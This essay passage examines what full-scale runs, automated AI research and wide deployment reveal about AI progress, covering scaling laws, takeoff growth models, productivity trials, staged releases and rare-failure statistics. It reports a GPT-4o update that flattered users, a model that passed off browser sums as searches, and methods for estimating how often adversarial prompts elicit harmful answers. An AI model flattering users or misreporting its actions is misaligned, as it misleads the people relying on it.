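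Longer forecasts have worked in games. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video-game environments and checked their forecasts at ten and a hundred times the computing power. The average game score was hard to predict because rewards do not rise evenly as an agent learns. Forecasts of an Elo rating, a system best known from chess, were much better. The researchers calculated it from which of two agents scored higher on each game level. In one game, ten times the computing power added about 241 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent would beat the weaker one about 80% of the time. The rating ranks agents but does not show whether either can finish the game. Zheng and colleagues also found that, over one range of computing power in the other game, the best model size fell as computing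 power rose. They argue that no scaling law exists for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

There is less evidence on scaling computing power at answer time, when a model spends more tokens reasoning before it replies. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on response length during training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling, and a curve fitted to the first half of the longer-response run correctly predicted the rest. This suggests that longer reasoning improves results, at least in mathematics. But they changed the limit as part of training, and two lengths are too few to show how quickly the benefit shrinks as responses get even longer.

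### What a full-scale run adds

A scaling law can stop holding at some size, which Lourie, Hu and Cho call a structural break. Suppose loss follows 2 + *C*<sup>−0.1</sup> until computing power *C* reaches 1,000,000, and then stays at 2.25 however much more the developer adds. Every run below that point gives the same result as if the law never broke. More small runs would improve the estimates of *E* and α, but they would not change the odds that the law breaks. A developer might still expect a break for reasons the fitted curve doesn't show, such as a shortage of new training text.

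A full-scale run tests the scaling law at a size that small runs cannot reach. If the loss matches the forecast, any break in the trend for loss probably lies at a larger scale, although the same uncertainty applies to the next model. Intermediate runs can help locate a break. A developer that triples its computing power each time will find one before going far past it, whereas a run ten thousand times larger than the last could go a long way past.

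A missed prediction is harder to interpret. The scaling law may have stopped holding, or the developer may have chosen poor settings or made a programming error, and it cannot repeat its largest run hundreds of times to find out which. Poor settings may be the less likely explanation at large scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million. But these models are tiny, and reinforcement learning adds more settings.

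A developer may be able to learn from a full-scale run without finishing it. With a method like that of Hu and colleagues, it could forecast the final scores after a fifth of the training and stop if they looked poor. That would save most of the running costs, but the developer would already have paid for the data centre. The forecast would also miss any break that came later in the run.

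## How fast AI progress would go once AI does the research

A scaling law forecasts what more computing power will add if training methods stay the same. Developers also keep improving the methods, and AI now does part of that work. If AI did all of it, each improvement would supply more or better researchers to find the next one. Progress might then speed up, or it might slow down because the easy improvements would soon be gone. Arguments about takeoff are mostly about which effect is stronger.

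### The growth model

Economists describe the two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it concerns the efficiency of software, *A*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

*R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much additional effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

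While people do the research, a laboratory has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady. If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort *R* rises in proportion to software efficiency *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

In this example β is 1, the first doubling takes 12 months, and the growth rate changes only between doublings.

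| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 242 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into 93 months. Real growth would hit some limit before then, so the model cannot describe the end of a takeoff, though it may describe the start.

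The times in the table also depend on the length of the first doubling. If it took 3 months instead of 12, they would all fall by three quarters. Even with *r* at 0.8, software would then become 32 times as efficient in about 20 months. That would still be a fast takeoff compared with the time it takes to make a treaty, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Estimates of *r*

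Past growth can be used to estimate *r*. If software has improved at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, and *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation using one estimate that software efficiency triples every year and others suggesting that research staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. That puts *r* at 1, on the boundary.

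The other estimates they list don't settle whether *r* is above 1. Estimates of yearly software improvement range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply an *r* between 0.4 and 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Eth and Davidson, among others, which found that software would not accelerate with a fixed research staff. This implies that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

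Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data are weak and the models probably have the wrong form, though they see some signs that *r* exceeds 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. That estimate seems reasonable, given that we know little more than that *r* is somewhere near 1.

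### Whether research labour can replace computing power

The table is based on the assumption that AI researchers need only the chips they run on. They also need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not increase the number of chips. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

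Suppose a laboratory multiplies its research labour by 100 without getting any more chips for experiments, and the two inputs carry equal weight.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

If σ is above 1, effort can keep rising without limit, and progress accelerates whenever *r* exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 2 in this example, because labour accounts for only half of the effort. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits how far effort can rise, and software alone could produce a lasting acceleration only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

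Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. Their first estimate is 2.58, well above 1 even with the larger of their two standard errors (0.66). But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, so they made a second estimate that counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments of this size became more expensive.

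Twenty-seven observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may measure different things. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

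Small experiments might get around the shortage of chips. A laboratory that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their conclusion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs, they could keep testing more ideas on the same chips. Whether they could depends partly on how far scaling laws can be trusted.

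### Chips and money

More capable AI could also design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model, in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive. Growth in the model accelerates without limit if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

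The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research, so the six years don't predict when that will happen. But the result does weaken the objection that chips will run short, because the additional output pays for more of them. In Forethought's judgement, feedback through chip technology alone has about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration, and feedback through chip production alone has about an 80% chance. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic feedback to work more slowly than feedback through software.

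Forecasters can think AI will soon do its own research without expecting this kind of acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts software improvements as well as additional chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. Clark's forecast and those in the study can both be right if *r* is low or experiments are scarce.

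### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from scores on many tests. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If *r* is 1, the feedback would sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubled research effort, so each point would have to add about 15%.

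To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers little help at the start, and use a later survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

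They therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but the margin is small. The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate such gains and because a gain on engineers' own tasks raises total research effort by less. But if software really improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% would exceed. The 9% is also an average over a period when the benefit per point seems to have been rising. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper say in a note on it that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

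Feedback too weak to sustain itself may still speed up software progress a great deal. At 9% per point, with *r* at 1, the feedback has just over half the strength required to sustain itself. In the model, that would eventually make software progress more than twice as fast as it would be with no feedback, as long as the supply of people and chips kept growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate is therefore not evidence that a self-sustaining takeoff has begun.

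### What the laboratories measure

The best evidence on how much research AI now does comes from companies that sell AI, and they choose which figures to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time and needs supervision.

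OpenAI announced in the same month that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Its agents still fail at more than half of real research tasks that would take a person much less time, so the system probably needs a lot of supervision.

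Several other measures come from the laboratories or from surveys. They all appear in Cunningham and colleagues' review, except for the figure on code written by Claude, which is in *RSI Is the New AGI*.

| Measure | Who measured it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude writes | Anthropic, as a share of its own code | 80%, up from less than 5% |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, counting lines | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
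| Productivity with AI | Anthropic's staff, estimating their own | About 4 times |
| Productivity with AI | Technical workers, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Choosing what to do next in research | Anthropic, comparing Claude with its researchers | Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models |
| Research computing power spent on AI that writes code | OpenAI, as a share of the total | 100 times as large after six months |

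Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a programmer with an AI assistant can easily write more code than a project needs. Researchers' spending on AI shows that they find it useful, but doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

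Direct comparisons with people are more informative, but they cover few tasks. IFP, an American policy think tank, describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for human researchers given a similar amount of time. That sample is small, with only two people working on one problem. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues review, AI usually beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but it often fails at complex debugging.

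If this activity is speeding up AI progress, models should be improving faster. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR later found an acceleration inside Anthropic, but its estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress there has doubled in speed.

### Friction, and replies to it

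In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but argues that progress will look more linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He thinks that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. Adding agents also helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, few people get much more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem soon, because copies of similar models tend to try similar things. He also expects people to keep arguing over who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips.

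Much of this friction is already in the growth model. Duplicated work lowers λ, and β covers the extra difficulty of improving a more complicated system. Human researchers faced both, so estimates of *r* from past growth include them. A sceptic who expects a lower *r* than those estimates has to argue that friction will slow AI researchers more than it slowed people. This is plausible for duplicated work, since 10,000 copies of one model probably have less varied ideas than 10,000 people. It's harder to see why complexity would slow AI researchers more than it slowed people.

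The force of Lambert's point about human supervision depends on how quickly the share of work that only people can do shrinks. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go 10 times as fast, however many agents the laboratory ran. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how quickly the human share shrinks as technology improves. If it halves each time technology doubles, the limit rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40, but the limit stops rising if the share stops shrinking. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In a simple METR forecast that IFP cites, AI performs over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, which would put the limit at about 100 times if all tasks took equally long.

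Even if these replies are right, local opposition to data centres could slow a technically possible takeoff if further progress depends on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that such opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What partial automation can reveal

A laboratory can measure how much AI helps with particular tasks without handing over all its research, by assigning tasks at random to people with and without AI and timing them. Self-reports are a poor substitute. Cunningham and colleagues point to an influential 2025 study of experienced programmers in which AI reduced productivity. They would like a trial that compares researchers using models of different ability, because the crucial number is the gain from one more point on the index.

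Researchers can also test the effect of scarce computing power now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expect almost no gain from doubling researchers alone but a large gain from doubling both, then σ is probably low, meaning that labour is a poor substitute for computing power.

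Early speed-ups can mislead. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times cheaper makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it another 10 times cheaper raises that figure to only 1.98, and no further improvement can raise it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think AI research is likely to have them. A laboratory that measured the first improvement might expect a takeoff if it didn't also check how much of the total cost AI could not reduce.

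Other limits may not appear until AI does nearly all the research. Doubling research labour in a trial reveals little about the effect of multiplying it by 100, which no company has come close to doing with a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms may also help only with larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, and in their most extreme example, a better algorithm adds nothing until training computing power grows enough to make use of it. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so this limit would have been easy to miss. It would appear only once AI improved software faster than companies could add chips.

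Even after AI took over all the research, *r* would take time to measure. In the first table, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if *r* is 1.2 and 13.8 months if it is 0.8. Nearly two years after the handover, a developer would still have to measure that doubling time to within about 14% to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is much less precise.

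## The economic value and misuse that only wide use reveals

A laboratory can time its own researchers, but most users will work elsewhere, on tasks the laboratory did not choose. The developer sets the task, the person attempting it and the standard for success in a test, but after release users decide what to ask for, their employers decide what to do with the answers, and attackers look for weaknesses the developer failed to check for. Even a perfect forecast of a model's test scores would not settle how people will use or misuse it.

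A developer can discover some of a model's economic value and misuse from a few dozen paid participants or from records of old conversations, but the rest appears only once very many people use the model. Wide use can also make a question harder to answer, as researchers found when they tried to measure how much AI helps programmers.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), an early trial, programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, put the speedup at 56%, but they object that the task is unlike most programming and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

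Becker and colleagues at METR studied real work instead. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each, and the typical project had over a million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

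| Who made the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| The trial itself | 19% more |

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it.

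The slowdown probably had as much to do with the developers and their code as with the model. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They said it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but it left out documentation or tests that the maintainers require. Many of those attempts would have passed a benchmark that checks only whether the code runs.

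Sixteen developers is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI may speed up people who work on new projects or unfamiliar code. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the earlier trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. When METR published these figures in February 2026, it called them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

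Suppose AI saves 90% of the time on 40 out of every 100 equally long tasks, and 5% on the other 60. The true saving is 39%, but if developers keep the 40 tasks out of the trial, it will show only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't say by how much. A trial is easiest to run before people depend on the tool, and once the tool is widely adopted, there may be no comparison group left for measuring its value.

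A survey needs no comparison group, but its answers may be no more accurate than the developers' estimates were. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but reported a smaller gain in the value of the work. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. In those months, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

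### More code, but not much more software

Faster coding may not benefit the people who use software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Commits, which are saved changes to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50% more projects than those without AI and released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

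They explain this by noting that people still do part of the work and cannot easily hand it over. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, 0.25. Under the equal weights used earlier for research labour and computing power, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same would raise output by 24%. However much AI effort grew, the total rise could not exceed 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is not far from the 30% they observed.

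The new apps may be valuable even though usage is flat. People have limited time for apps, so a better one may replace a worse one. Much useful software also never appears in a marketplace, because companies write it for themselves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the human part of the work at one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code. The average number that active developers wrote each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It is less certain how much of that increase AI caused. The paper's main estimate is that AI caused a 46% increase. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet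 adopted AI, give 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. He, Agarwal and colleagues think these two methods understate a benefit that grows as people use the tools more.

The number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but defects can take longer to appear. Over nine months, monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. He and colleagues did not measure what the additional code was worth.

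Their results also fit the METR trial. The gain was 44% in newer repositories but only 12% in those created before 2022, and the 12% could be due to chance. An employer with a lot of old code might therefore learn little from a start-up's experience.

Across a whole country, the average gain looks smaller still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that American programmers publish, and that it has raised output by 3.6%. But averages can hide large gains for a few people. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could write in 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated how long the code would have taken to write without AI, so those estimates could be well off.

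A government that judged the value of an AI lead by how quickly models write code could overestimate that value several times over. So far, even a company with unlimited access to the tools has needed ten months to double a metric it chose itself, though organisations may yet remove the bottlenecks.

### The misuse developers feared and the misuse they found

Developers have also had to guess how people would misuse their systems. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions over the following nine months, partly because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

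That was weak evidence that the largest version would be harmless. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, and people need time to find uses for a new tool, including bad ones. Anyone could also run a published copy on their own computer, where OpenAI could not monitor its use.

OpenAI kept GPT-3, the next model, on its own computers and sold access to it from June 2020, so it could see much more of how people used it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common. It had limited the length of the model's answers because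 it feared long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the limit made little difference to how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts could be the greater danger.

A test probably could not have revealed this, since the answer depended on what strangers wanted to do. But OpenAI's list contains only the misuse it detected. Spammers are fairly easy to catch because they send large amounts of similar text, whereas a skilled propagandist would try to look like an ordinary customer. Frequency is also a poor guide to harm, because one serious attack could do more damage than thousands of spam messages.

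OpenAI has since made learning from use a general policy. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes OpenAI's earlier caution over GPT-2 to a belief that AI would advance in sudden jumps. It argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This argument is good as long as the next system's dangers resemble the current one's on a larger scale. OpenAI learned how to detect spam from the spam GPT-3 produced, but nobody could have learned much from GPT-3 about attacks it was unable to carry out.

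### An update that passed its checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

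OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update scored well on the company's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

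A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks may have contributed to the problem. So the mistake lay in what OpenAI measured, and finding it did not require millions more users. OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy before the release, and it began adding one to its release process afterwards.

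OpenAI learned from wide use how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could hardly have learned from a test. These requests had been much less common a year earlier, and they made ChatGPT's flattery more dangerous.

OpenAI now tries to use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. An AI grader then counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was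 right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

Its estimates of the exact rates are less dependable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical error was a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model would have been about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed.

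Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to imperfect imitation of the model's tools. With perfect imitation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about fairly common behaviour before release. But the models were successive versions of one product, released within months of each other. A model with a new ability may attract people who never appeared in the old conversations.

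### Failures too rare for a test to show

Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 conversations and sees no serious failures. If the true rate of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so at the usual 95% confidence level the developer can rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. A model that failed at that rate would produce 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have reached a billion conversations if each had held two.

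If *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a billion conversations would probably contain no more than one failure, the developer would need three billion clean tests, more than the release itself would produce. Even this assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. Replaying old conversations still requires a large sample to detect rare failures. OpenAI says its replay method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and at that rate a billion messages would still include 5,000 cases.

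A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might comply if someone sent the same request thousands of times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the probability that a request produces the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability, instead of only recording whether the behaviour occurred. Researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write it.

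Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and the danger comes mainly from the few that have the highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest value grows in a regular way with the number of requests *n*:

−log(highest elicitation probability) = *K* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>

They estimate the constants *K* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. On a logarithmic scale, the probability has moved a third of the way towards certainty. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in requests moves it a third of the remaining way.

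| Number of different requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures and might think the model is safe. By the time users have sent 100,000 requests, somebody has probably found one that makes the model fail about once in 60 attempts. An attacker who repeats that request 60 times has a nearly two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

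When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider set of tests, the figure was 72%. Even an estimate this rough is useful to a developer who otherwise knows only that nothing has gone wrong yet. But their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, which is too far to extrapolate by the earlier rule of thumb.

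Newer methods make rare answers easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to create an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers often enough to study. If one in 10 of the unsafe version's replies is harmful, and the original is a thousandth as likely to write those answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies related ideas to cases where a model uses extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimates how often they occur for a given mix of prompts.

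In each case the researcher has to supply the prompts or say how common they are. Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release will be like those in the test, only more numerous, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. A developer can therefore use better statistics to learn much of what it would learn from the volume of use, but very little of what it would learn from people trying new things.

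### Releasing a model in stages

Developers who need real users can start with a few. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines a staged release as one made in steps over a set period, with time between steps to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Developers can also restrict access to chosen customers, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-3, or run a monitored trial with a comparison group, as METR did.

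| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | How use and misuse develop as more people get the model, or as larger versions come out | Misuse that only the last stage makes possible |
| Limited access | Unexpected uses, which the developer can discuss with the people involved | The behaviour of attackers and of anyone else the developer would not have chosen |
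| Monitored trial | How much the model changes an outcome, such as the time a task takes | Rare failures, slow changes in organisations, and anything nobody thought to measure |

A staged release works only if the developer can stop between stages. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers, and planned to publish the model's weights (its parameters) later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, and Stability AI had no way to withdraw the copies. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update in a day because it had not released the model's weights.

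When access is limited, what developers learn depends heavily on who gets it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should choose the early users, because testers picked by the developer may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. A board could also admit people whose interests the developer had overlooked. It would be unlikely to admit criminals, but experts paid to attack the model can stand in for some of them.

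Small groups of users also can't rule out rare failures. If 10,000 early users each have 30 conversations and none goes badly wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 failures in a billion conversations. That rate may be acceptable for calculator hacking, but it is far too high for a failure that could kill people.

The best way to measure economic value may be a staged release that doubles as a trial. A developer could give a new model to a random half of the companies on its waiting list and make the others wait six months. It should select whole companies rather than individual programmers, because the extra code review falls on colleagues who may not use the model. The developer would lose six months of sales to the companies that wait, and the comparison would fail if a competitor sold those companies a similar model in the meantime.

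## What nuclear and missile tests settled that calculation could not

The designers of the first atomic bomb could not start with a tiny explosion, the way an AI developer can start a release with a few users. A chain reaction dies out without a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, so no miniature bomb could show them what a full-sized one would do. Declassified records now show what designers expected of many bombs and what happened, so researchers can use them to check when calculation was enough.

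### Questions settled on paper

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having tested one like it in a nuclear explosion. The bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller amounts of uranium-235, and engineers had fired the gun with ordinary uranium, which cannot explode in this way. Combining the two results required little new theory. A full test would also have used up nearly all the uranium-235 the country had.

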